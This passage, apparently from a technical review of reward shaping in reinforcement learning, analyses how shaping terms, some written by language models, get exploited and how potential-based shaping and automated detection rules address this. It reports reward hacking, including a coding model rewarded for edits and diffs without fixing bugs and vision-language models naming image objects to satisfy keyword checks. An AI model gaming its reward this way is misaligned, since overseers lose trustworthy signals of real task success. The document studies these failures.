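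A reward function learned from human preferences can end up rewarding a state for its value, meaning the future reward it makes likely. In a common method, people compare short clips of behavior, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. Someone may prefer a clip that ends on the top rung of a ladder because the key is now close. The program treats that choice as a judgment only of what has already happened in the clip, so it assigns the reward to reaching the rung.

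In an idealized version, with unlimited comparisons of single steps and people who judge by V\*, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant. The degree of conflation is then 1. In the three-state example, this makes staying at the instrumental goal the best policy for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/50, M only has to exceed about 1.02.

The ladder case involves both goal mismatch and repetition. The agent gets reward for standing on a rung, although the task is to get the key, and it stays there only because the reward continues. The once-per-episode test would therefore point to repetition, even though the reward was for the wrong thing from the start. The test would also be hard to carry out, because a learned reward function is a neural network, with no separate line of code where a designer could add a flag for the rung.

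The three-state example has no episodes, so the test needs adapting. The agent could receive the shaping reward once per trip, and again only after it has visited the terminal goal. With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, staying at the instrumental goal would then give an average reward of −1 in the long run, and always moving would again be the best policy.

The agent's behavior in another Atari game, Private Eye, is harder to classify. The agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding and sometimes jumped up but missed. Marklund and colleagues infer that the learned function also rewarded almost catching the suspect, and they treat this as a separate problem from conflation. If the function can't distinguish a near miss from a catch, a single near miss would earn the full reward, and a cap would not fix the problem.

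### Misread environments

Reward code written by a language model may target the right goal but misuse the variables. Wang and colleagues call this *semantic/API misunderstanding* (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). This and reward flooding were the two failures that recurred in their audit of functions written from a basic prompt. They mention two forms of it, wrong action numbers and fields that the interface doesn't document.

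MiniGrid represents actions as integers. Action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but a language model may mistake the numbers for compass directions. Wang and colleagues warn about this in the prompt for revising a reward.

Suppose a model writes code that adds 0.02 for action 0 to draw the agent right, towards the door, but action 0 actually turns the agent left. An agent that turns left forever collects 0.02 at every step, which again adds up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. If a cap limited the bonus to a single turn, the agent would have no reason to keep turning. The test would therefore attribute the problem to repetition, although the code still rewards the wrong action.

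A shaping term that relies on an undocumented field can fail without raising an error. If the code looks up a field such as `has_key` with Python's `.get()` method and the field doesn't exist, the method returns an empty value, the agent never receives the bonus, and the policy trains on the task's own reward alone. Capping the bonus has no effect, so the policy still fails, but this isn't goal mismatch because the term never rewarded anything. Recording each component separately, as Eureka does, would reveal that the term stays at zero.

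Wang and colleagues later wrote a prompt that specified the full interface. It listed all seven actions with their numbers, explained the three layers of the observation, and allowed the code to use only nine named `info` fields. They tested it with three language models on two tasks, with ten seeds for each combination. An automated check found no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers in the first or final reward functions.

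The errors therefore seem to come largely from an incomplete description of the environment, though the evidence is stronger for fields than for actions. A check for invalid numbers can't detect a valid action number, such as 0, used with the wrong meaning.

It is also unclear how much these errors reduced success, because Wang and colleagues report no success rate for a policy trained on a misread interface. Claude Haiku 4.5's first drafts on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3% success with the basic prompt and 79.2% with the full one, but the full prompt also contained advice about repeated rewards and weak bonuses.

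A fuller interface isn't always better, either. On KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid puzzle, removing the text that describes the latest event raised average success after revision from 55.2% to 86.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text led the model to write overly specific rules. This explanation is tentative because the comparison used five seeds and separately generated functions, and success varied widely between seeds.

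### A measurement in place of the goal

Even a designer who understands the environment may choose a measurement that the agent can raise in an unintended way. In an early example, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. One shaping term rewarded the height of the upper brick's bottom face, as a sign that the arm had lifted the brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over instead, which raised the bottom face without lifting the brick.

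If the two bricks are the same height, the measurement can't distinguish a correctly stacked brick from one lying upside down on the table, because the bottom face is one brick's height above the table in both cases. Giving the reward only once doesn't help, because a single flip earns the same reward as a single successful stack.

#### Coding agents and activity

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem in software repair. In six runs, SW1 to SW6, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub projects. The model worked on each bug by issuing commands in an isolated container. In SW1, the reward was 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

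The training method compares several attempts at the same bug and learns from the differences in their rewards. When every attempt failed, the rewards were identical and the model had nothing to learn from. Within about 30 training steps of SW1, the model's outputs had shrunk to around four tokens (word fragments).

SW4 added shaping terms that rewarded signs of work, such as output length, the number of commands and producing a diff (a record of changed lines). Failed attempts could now earn different rewards, and SW4 was the first run with a stable reward signal. SW6 also used shaping and remained stable until Verma stopped it at step 146. By then only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards came from the same bugs as before.

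Verma concludes that the shaping terms taught the model to make more edits, run more tests and produce more diffs without fixing more bugs. This is plausible because, under the reward rules, an attempt could earn credit for all three without fixing anything.

The published figures support this account less well. The average reward in SW6 fell slightly, from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. If the policy had been learning to collect more reward for activity, the average should have risen, unless that reward had already reached a ceiling. Verma's summary of the final state doesn't give the number of edits or test runs.

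The runs also don't isolate the effect of shaping. SW4 changed both the reward and how the training loss was averaged, and SW6 changed several training settings at once, although Verma describes the runs as a series of single changes. He lists other possible causes, including the model's size, the small number of bugs and the use of a single final reward for an attempt of about ten turns.

The once-per-episode test is inconclusive here. Even if each reward were available only once, an attempt could collect them all with one pointless edit, one test run and one diff, so the terms clearly reward the wrong thing. But if the model is too weak to fix most of the bugs, it would also fail with well-chosen terms. Retraining with a cap could not show whether the failure comes from the terms or from the model's weakness.

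#### Bonuses for visual evidence

Language models that take images as input can receive a bonus for referring to what is in the picture, to encourage them to base their answers on the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this bonus with four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model. Each model saw an image with a question, which it had to answer if harmless and refuse if risky.

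One reward compared keywords in the response with those in a reference answer. Another added a check for visual evidence and a penalty for invented details, again using keywords. After training, a much larger model judged what share of the responses showed reward hacking.

| Model size (parameters) | Answer keywords only | With visual evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
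| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The share rose at every size, but only by two to three and a half percentage points. On ambiguous questions, the smallest model's share rose more, from 30.6% to 36.7%. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can satisfy the keyword check by naming an object without using it to reach the answer. Because the evidence check and the penalty were added together, these differences don't show the effect of the bonus alone.

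In a second experiment, on questions about charts, a vision-language model rather than a keyword program checked the evidence. Adding the evidence reward then lowered reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the more reliable check and say they varied only the verifier, but the task also changed. The same model checked the evidence during training and judged the results, so part of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy that judge.

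A cap would probably make little difference to the keyword reward, because each response is a complete episode and is scored once. Even if the score rose with each object named and a cap prevented that, a single irrelevant mention would still earn credit, so the test suggests goal mismatch.

### When a slightly wrong term still helps

A shaping term may not have to be exactly right to work. A bonus for a useful step may lead the agent most of the way to the goal, and the task's own reward can lead it the rest of the way. The key and door bonuses in DoorKey reward steps toward the goal as if they were goals themselves, yet policies trained with the hand-designed versions of these bonuses reached the goal in every episode. Marklund and colleagues reject this view as a general rule because it fails in their three-state example.

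The same example also shows when the objection holds. If M stays at 20, ε stays at 1/50, and exploration rarely gets past the instrumental goal, an agent without shaping mostly learns that this state carries a penalty of 1 and may start to avoid it. A shaping term above 1 makes the state attractive, and always moving is still the best policy if the term is below about 1.39. Above that, staying at the instrumental goal is better. If ε is 1/100, so that the terminal goal is harder to reach again, the limit falls to about 1.20.

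A one-time bonus does less harm if the agent can collect it and still finish the task. Suppose DoorKey gave a bonus of 0.2 for visiting a corner that added ten steps to the route, with the same 640-step limit and discount factor as before. Arriving at step 50 instead of step 40 would lower the discounted goal reward from 0.63 to 0.56. The agent would gain from the detour, but it would gain more if it then went on to the goal. The misplaced bonus would slow a policy that had learned the whole route, but it wouldn't lower the policy's success rate.

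That protection disappears when the agent has only one chance and uses it to collect the bonus. A model that gives one answer to a question can't first name irrelevant objects for the bonus and then submit a better answer. Even so, a flawed term may be better than the alternative. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, an even simpler reward that scored only the structure of the output led to reward hacking in 42.6% of the smallest model's responses, compared with 27.7% for the reward with the faulty evidence check.

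Shaping helps less when the agent can already learn from the task's own reward. In Wang and colleagues' study, policies trained without shaping succeeded in 27.2% of episodes on FourRooms, a MiniGrid task in which the agent searches four connected rooms for a goal. The success rate fell to 17.7% with hand-designed shaping and to 19.9% with shaping functions that Haiku wrote in one attempt. Wang and colleagues don't identify the cause, so these results aren't evidence of goal mismatch in particular, but they show that a plausible shaping term can make learning worse.

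## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that *potential-based shaping* never changes which policy is best, whatever the environment. Such shaping terms therefore don't need the environment-specific arithmetic used in the earlier examples to check whether a term was dangerous.

The designer starts with a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a score. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

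F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in training. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher score and loses reward by moving back. According to the theorem, any policy that is optimal with F added to the task's own reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too. The scores can be badly wrong, as long as they are bounded.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term without this form changes the best policy in some environment, though it may be harmless in the environment at hand. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the result by working out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who doesn't know the task well enough to use that larger set can still use potential-based shaping.

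### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. After discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent enters the state and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. The same happens with every state between the first and the last, so the sum collapses to

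γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γ^N shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

This covers mediocre policies as well as the best one. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy whose shaped return is within 0.05 of the best possible is also within 0.05 of the best on the task's own reward. The cancellation happens within each episode, however the agent chose its actions, so it also holds for a policy that sees only part of the grid, as in DoorKey.

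### Picking up and dropping the key

Let the potential in DoorKey be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 | 0.198 |
| Goes on holding it | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 | −0.002 |
| Drops it | 0.99 × 0 − 0.2 | −0.2 |

If the agent drops the key one step after picking it up, the loss of 0.2 comes a step later and is worth 0.198 after discounting, so the total is exactly zero. If the agent holds the key for longer, the small penalties for holding it make up the difference and the total is still zero. The agent therefore gains nothing however often it repeats this, whereas an unflagged bonus of 0.2 for each pickup adds up to about 10.

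The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget. Without it, the shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which exceeds the correct one by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. In this example, leaving out γ gives the agent an extra reward of 0.002 for each step on which it has the key. This is the same kind of reward as in Claude Haiku 4.5's first draft, but a fifth of the 0.01 per step given there.

The interface that Wang and colleagues give their language model already supports potential-based shaping:

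```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    gamma = 0.99                         # must match the training setup
    old = state.get("potential", 0.0)    # potential of the state just left

    new = 0.2 if info["carrying_type"] == "key" else 0.0
    if terminated or truncated:
        new = 0.0                        # the episode ends here

    state["potential"] = new
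    return reward + gamma * new - old, state
```

This code starts from a stored potential of 0, which is right for DoorKey because the agent begins without the key.

### When the episode ends

The code sets the potential to zero on the last step because the proof above assumes that the episode never ends. In an episode that stops after N steps, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop.

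*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighboring state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the second state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. All commonly used discount factors are above this threshold.

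Setting the potential of the last state to zero solves the problem, because the shaping reward on the final step then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward from the final step, but that doesn't work because the same gap in potential could occur one step before the end. When an episode stops at a step limit, the state the agent is in counts as final, so its potential is also set to zero, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

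In DoorKey, an agent that reaches the goal at step 40 with the key in hand therefore gets 0.94 − 0.2 = 0.74 on the last step. An agent that picks up the key but stays away from the goal also loses the shaping reward for the key, through deductions while it holds the key and a final deduction when time runs out. The discounted shaping total is zero for both agents, so the 0.2 deduction doesn't penalize success, and their returns differ only by the goal reward.

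### What a one-time bonus does instead

A one-time bonus is close to this safe form. If the state includes the flag that records the bonus, the corresponding potential is 0 before the flag is set and 0.2 afterward. The flag never switches back during an episode, so the agent can't lose the potential by dropping the key. Ng and colleagues used a potential of this kind in a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered markers in order. They expanded the state to record which markers it had collected.

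| | One-time bonus | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Step on which the agent gets the key | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| Each later step | 0 | −0.002 |
| Last step of the episode | 0 | −0.2 |
| Discounted total, key at step 10 | 0.18 | 0 |

The one-time bonus lacks the discount correction, and the agent keeps it when the episode ends. These two differences account for the whole 0.18. The flag keeps the total small, which rules out repeated event exploitation, but the agent still has a reason to collect the bonus.

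That reason can justify a detour. In the earlier example of a corner that adds ten steps to the route, the detour lowers the discounted goal reward by about 0.07. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for reaching the corner at step 10 is worth 0.18 after discounting, so the best policy under the shaped reward goes there first. Any bonus above about 0.08 would have this effect. In the potential-based version, visiting the corner adds nothing overall, so the best policy goes straight to the goal.

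The key and door bonuses in DoorKey are much less of a problem, since the agent has to fetch the key and open the door anyway, and the bonuses can only make it do so sooner. Suppose the agent gets the key at step 10 and reaches the goal at step 40. Getting the key one step sooner earns it about 0.002 more, while reaching the goal one step later reduces its goal reward by about 0.007. It would have to get the key about four steps sooner to make up for reaching the goal one step later.

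Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-time bonus can still change which routes an agent prefers, and they don't claim that the functions in their study are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Some of those functions lack the discount correction and also contain other kinds of terms, such as penalties for making no progress.

### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that a state always has the same potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change while the agent is learning. Their shaping term is

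F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The program has to subtract the potential that s had on arrival, even if the function has since changed. The sum then cancels as before. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with potentials that kept changing at random and never settled.

If the program instead uses the current potential function for both the old and new states, the shaping rewards may not cancel. Suppose holding the key has a potential of 0.2 when the agent picks it up, but the function changes this to 0.1 before the agent drops it. After discounting, the agent gains 0.198 and loses 0.099. The DoorKey code above avoids this because it stores each state's potential when the agent reaches it.

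This extension matters for systems that update the reward in the middle of a run, which Wang and colleagues' system doesn't do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of such methods, including shaping by language models and other large pretrained models. According to the review, the guarantee for changing rewards depends on how the training program works. One concern is that the replay buffer, a store of past steps that some algorithms reuse, can mix shaping rewards from an old potential with rewards from a new one. Another is that reward normalization rescales rewards as training proceeds, so an agent may gain potential on one scale and lose it on another.

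### A language model as the source of the potential

Since the theorem holds even when the scores are bad, a language model could supply the scores. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes a system in which the language model first breaks a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key. During training, the model receives a description of the current state and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. The program multiplies this score by a constant c to get the potential, then computes the shaping term from the potential. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that even an arbitrarily wrong score can then slow learning but not change the best policy.

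They checked the claim by calculation in an environment with three states. Moving forward twice reaches the end and earns a reward of 1, while the other action brings a penalty of 0.1 and returns the agent to the start. Moving forward remained the best policy under each of the four potentials tested, including one with values 10 to 20 times the reward.

The check is less general than it seems. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the shaped value of the best policy is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. The 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state, which should have been zero under Grześ's rule. This does no harm here because the task has only one ending and the extra value makes reaching it more attractive. A potential of −2 in the final state would have made it better never to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 can't cause that failure, but in a task with several endings they could still favor the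 wrong one.

The proof also has a gap where the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent has just picked up the key. The language model scores this state as 1 for the subgoal "pick up the key", and the program adds that potential. On the next step the subgoal is to open the door, the same state scores perhaps 0, and the program subtracts 0. The agent keeps the difference, so the system in effect gives a bonus of c for each completed subgoal. The system also rewrites its plan at intervals, and if a new plan contained the old subgoal again, the agent could drop the key and collect the bonus a second time. The system would close this gap if it scored each new state for the subgoal that applies from then on and stored that score as Devlin and Kudenko's method requires.

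Hounwanou and colleagues also warn about malformed output. Their program forces every score into the range from 0 to 1, and they say the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of outputs are malformed or out of range, though they don't derive that figure. The damage depends on how the program handles a bad reply. A wrong score still cancels if the program adds and later subtracts the same number. If the program requests a score twice and gets two different answers, the errors add noise but may cancel on average. A program that skips the shaping term whenever it can't read a reply is more dangerous. If replies tended to be unreadable on the steps where the agent drops the key, the agent would keep its reward for each pickup and could again gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

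None of this came up in training, because Hounwanou and colleagues never trained a policy with the shaping on. Scoring takes about two language model calls per step, so training would have taken weeks on their hardware. Their experiment on DoorKey-6×6 set c to zero and tested only the subgoals, with three seeds and 30,000 steps each. Policies with subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and ordinary policies in 28.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. They say this task usually requires about 500,000 steps, so neither figure is very informative.

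The experiment did reveal a fault in the planning. The language model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", while the completion checker looked for phrases like "unlock the door". In all three runs the agent never advanced past its first subgoal. In a separate test on 20 MiniGrid tasks, the same model's plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that people had listed and added about five unnecessary ones per plan. These results concern language models as planners and don't measure the quality of their potentials.

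### What the theorem doesn't promise

The theorem concerns the best policy under the shaped reward, and a training run of limited length may end far from that policy. A poor potential can make this worse by leading the agent to spend a long time in unhelpful parts of the environment.

Many algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with a fixed potential learns in the same way as an unshaped agent whose estimates start at the values of the potential. The result applies to algorithms that let the designer set these starting estimates, and Devlin and Kudenko showed that it fails when the potential changes over time. A fixed potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects. Learning is faster if the guess is good and slower if the agent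 has to unlearn it.

The ideal potential is V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. In practice a designer can only approximate V\*. In a grid world where each step cost 1 and a move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

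Potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential rewards the *change* in V\*, so the agent gains no shaping reward by staying in a promising state. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the agent instead received a reward equal to V\* on every step it stayed in such a state, which made the worst policy look best. If the shaping term of 2 at their instrumental goal were a potential, the agent would gain 2 on arrival and lose 2 on departure. Staying there would then average −1 per step, and always moving would again be the best policy.

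Potential-based shaping also doesn't fix a fault in the task's own reward, because it leaves the best policy under that reward unchanged. It might help the boat in CoastRunners learn to race sooner, but circling in the lagoon would still bring more reward than racing, by the same margin as before.

### Whether generated rewards should have to use this form

Most rewards that language models write are not potential-based, partly because nobody asks the models for potential-based terms. For example, the prompt that Wang and colleagues used leaves out the discount factor that the correct term needs. In other systems, the theorem does not apply because the generated reward replaces the task's reward, so there is no original best policy to preserve. Bahrpeyma's review distinguishes such replacement from shaping, which adds to the task's reward. Eureka is a replacement method, since its policies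 train on the generated reward alone.

Some terms are meant to change the best policy. Eureka's language model, for example, added a penalty on spin for the robot hand to change how the hand moved. A potential can't express a lasting preference like that, so forcing such a term into potential-based form would defeat its purpose.

People who write rewards by hand mostly avoid potential-based shaping too. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping that isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Earlier reports that potential-based shaping speeds up learning came mainly from grid worlds and other small systems.

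Sparse tasks also give a good reason to hesitate before using potential-based shaping, because the property that makes it safe makes it a weaker guide for an agent that has never succeeded. In DoorKey with the potential above, every episode that misses the goal has a discounted shaping total of zero, whether or not the agent fetched the key. The 0.198 reward for picking up the key can steer early learning, but once the agent's estimates account for the negative shaping rewards that follow, fetching the key has no advantage until the agent has found the goal. A one-time bonus isn't cancelled in this way, so the agent keeps fetching the key and gets more chances to find the goal behind the door.

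Hounwanou and colleagues recommend that anyone using shaping terms from a language model either base them on a potential or justify not doing so. That seems reasonable for terms that are only meant to guide learning. It would add little work if the language model wrote the potential once, as a Python function, and fixed code handled the discount factor, the stored values and the end of the episode. The model could then make mistakes about the task without creating a loop that earns more reward than finishing. A stricter rule would be hard to defend at present, because agents trained with hand-designed bonuses that lack the guarantee already solve DoorKey-8×8. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hounwanou and colleagues trained policies on a potential from a language model to see whether they would solve it too.

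## Detecting the failures with task metrics and failure labels

Most generated shaping terms lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so a fault may show up only after a policy has trained on them. The usual check is to compare the shaped return with the task metric, because the shaped return rises during training both when a policy learns the task and when it learns to exploit a bonus.

### Four combinations of return and success

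| | Low success | High success |
|---|---|---|
| High shaped return | Repetition, goal mismatch, or a policy partway through learning | Normal success, or success by unwanted means |
| Low shaped return | Weak shaping, a term that never pays, or a task too hard for the training budget | Slow solutions, or heavy penalties in the reward |

A high return with low success is the classic sign of reward hacking, and the circling agent in DoorKey-8×8 shows this pattern. But a policy that is learning normally can show it too, because it collects the bonuses for the key and the door before it finds the goal.

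When both numbers are low, the reward function may not be at fault. On BlockedUnlockPickup, a MiniGrid task where the agent must move a ball out of the way before it can use the door, none of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, including hand-designed shaping, got above 0.8% success.

An agent can have a low return with high success if it solves the task slowly, as in the earlier example of reaching the goal at step 600 of 640, or if the reward function includes a heavy penalty. Claude Haiku 4.5's first draft for DoorKey deducted 0.02 for every step in the last fifth of the episode. By step 600 these deductions total about 1.75, far more than the 0.61 the agent receives from the goal and the two bonuses.

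### Three warning rules

Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into automatic rules. After each probe run, their program computes the success rate and the mean shaped reward per episode. If success has reached 95%, the search stops and full training begins. Otherwise the program applies three rules:

- *Suspected hacking:* mean shaped reward above 0.5 and success rate below 0.2.
- *Weak shaping:* mean shaped reward below 0.1 and success rate below 0.1.
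- *Plateau:* more than 1,000 probe episodes, a success rate between 0.1 and 0.7, and an improvement of less than 0.05 over the probe run.

The plateau rule never fires in the main MiniGrid experiments because their probe runs last only 500 episodes, so any apparent effect of the rule in those experiments must be noise.

Wang and colleagues call the hacking rule an operational heuristic and say that it doesn't prove reward hacking, but the language model receives a more definite warning, "REWARD HACKING DETECTED".

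The rule can easily go wrong, as an example from DoorKey shows. The figures below are calculated by hand and do not come from the experiments. They assume that in every episode the agent fetches the key, opens the door and receives each bonus once, and that any success comes at step 40.

| Key and door bonuses | Success rate | Mean shaped reward | Hacking warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0% | 0.45 | no |
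| 0.2 and 0.25 | 10% | 0.54 | yes |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 | no |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | yes |

With the smaller bonuses, the warning appears only when the agent begins to succeed, at a success rate of about 5%, and disappears at 20%. With two bonuses of 0.5, an agent that opens the door but hasn't yet found the goal triggers the warning immediately, although no event repeats and both bonuses reward necessary steps. Haiku used bonuses of this size in the example that Wang and colleagues publish in full, where it raised its milestone bonuses to 0.5 in the second revision.

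The rule does catch the function that gave a reward of 0.02 for each forward move. The success rate was about 5%, and an agent that circles for a whole episode collects a reward of nearly 10. The rule would probably have caught this function even before the policy learned to circle. An untrained agent that picks among seven actions at random chooses to move forward about 91 times in 640 steps, and collects about 0.9 even if walls block half of those moves.

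But the rule misses the other flooding case. Haiku's first draft, which gave a bonus for holding the key, reached 29% success in the probe run, too high to trigger the hacking rule. The next two versions reached 67% and 78%. At these success rates, none of the three rules could have been triggered at any point in the published example. Haiku removed the holding bonus anyway, perhaps because the revision prompt always includes a warning against per-step bonuses.

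### Removing the rules and moving the thresholds

To see which rules matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the whole procedure with three seeds. In UnlockPickup, the last task below, the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box.

| Task | All rules | No hacking rule | No weak-shaping rule | No plateau rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
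| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Removing the hacking rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule had raised false alarms there, leading the language model to damage working reward functions. They say they keep the rule partly because it provides a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup. Their table doesn't support this, since success on that task was 21% with the rule and 25% without it.

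The evidence for the false-alarm explanation is also weak. Removing the plateau rule lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, the largest change in the table, even though that rule never fires. Wang and colleagues accept that this drop is only variation between reruns. If reruns alone can move the average by 53 points, the 29-point gain from removing the hacking rule may also be chance, and so may the 29-point drop on DoorKey-8×8 from removing the weak-shaping rule.

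They also varied each threshold separately, with up to five seeds per setting. The middle value is always the default.

| Threshold | Values | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: shaped reward above | 0.3 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 80% / 94% / 99% | 74% / 53% / 48% |
| Hacking: success below | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 90% / 95% / 86% | 47% / 35% / 32% |
| Weak-shaping cutoff | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 98% / 94% / 99% | 71% / 53% / 66% |
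| Plateau cutoff (inactive) | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 80% / 94% / 66% | 100% / 53% / 69% |

The plateau cutoff was inactive and couldn't affect the results, yet changing it moved the average by 28 points on DoorKey-8×8 and by 47 on KeyCorridor. Changing the thresholds that could have an effect moved neither average that far. The sweep therefore can't show which setting is best, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have found one.

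These results don't support the false-alarm explanation either. Raising the cutoff for shaped reward to 1.0 and lowering the success bound to 0.1 both reduce the number of hacking warnings, so both should have improved KeyCorridor if false warnings were the problem. The average rose with the lower success bound but fell slightly with the higher cutoff.

The length of the probe run may matter more. With three seeds per setting, KeyCorridor averaged 49% with probes of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. DoorKey-8×8 averaged 67%, 100% and 98%, with the 67% due to one seed that failed completely while the other two succeeded. A longer probe gives a slow learner more time to reach the goal before the program evaluates the reward function, but it gives the final policy no extra practice because the full training run starts from scratch. The success of all three KeyCorridor seeds at 800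 episodes is encouraging, but all three also succeeded in the sweep above when the threshold was changed for a rule that never fired.

### Locomotion, where every run looks like a failure

The clearest false alarms came from two simulated robots, HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional runner) and Hopper (which has one leg). Their standard reward adds points for forward speed at every step and subtracts points for effort. The tasks have no finish line, so the simulator never records a success.

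Wang and colleagues first ran their rules on these tasks without changing them. The program recorded every episode as unsuccessful, so the success rate was zero, while the mean reward was around 2,000. Both conditions of the hacking rule therefore held after every probe run, whatever the policy did. The language model received the warning in each round and removed terms that had been helping the robot.

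The replacement does not use success. It compares the mean return in the first half of a probe run with the mean in the second half. If the second mean is below 90% of the first, the program reports that return is declining. If the two differ by less than 5% of the first, it reports that return has stagnated. A new prompt leaves out the success rate and suggests bonuses for speed milestones and stability, kept below 10% of the typical episode return.

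| Reward function | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| Written in one attempt | 2,190 | 485 |
| Revised with the success-based rules | 2,040 | 525 |
| Revised with the return-trend rules | 2,215 | 472 |

The new rules eliminated the false hacking warnings but barely changed performance. On HalfCheetah, they did about as well as no revision. On Hopper, the version with the false warnings has the highest average in the table, though the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The new rules were also run on six seeds instead of ten. The old rule was certainly faulty, but it is unclear whether it harmed the final policies.

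Hopper mostly needed more training. Training with the standard reward for 1,600 episodes gave a return of 882. The success-based procedure used the same total number of episodes for its probes and final run combined. The revision procedure uses 600 of its episodes on probe policies that it then discards.

The return-trend rules also miss some failures, because a policy that is getting better at exploiting a bonus has a rising shaped return. For a running robot, distance covered would be a natural task metric, and a program could compare it with the shaped return the way the original rule compares success.

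### Successful policies that ignore the instruction

A robot told to push a package to a target might throw it there instead. The simulator records a success and the return is high, so comparing success with return will not reveal the problem.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, look for such cases with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write several candidate reward functions. RDA trains a policy on each candidate and records three episodes per policy. GPT-5 then receives sampled frames and the value of every reward component at those steps. It scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The candidate with the best average score becomes the basis for the next round, for five rounds in total.

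The comparison covered 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as plugging in a charger, and four tasks for a simulated humanoid, such as moving a package. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with the same language model and training budget. Eureka received summary statistics for each reward component and the success rate, but no images.

They measured success with the simulator's own test. To measure *alignment*, meaning how closely a policy followed the instruction, they had a different model, GPT-4.1, rate videos from 1 to 5. Each task had 60 ratings, from three training seeds, five videos per seed and four ratings per video.

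| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
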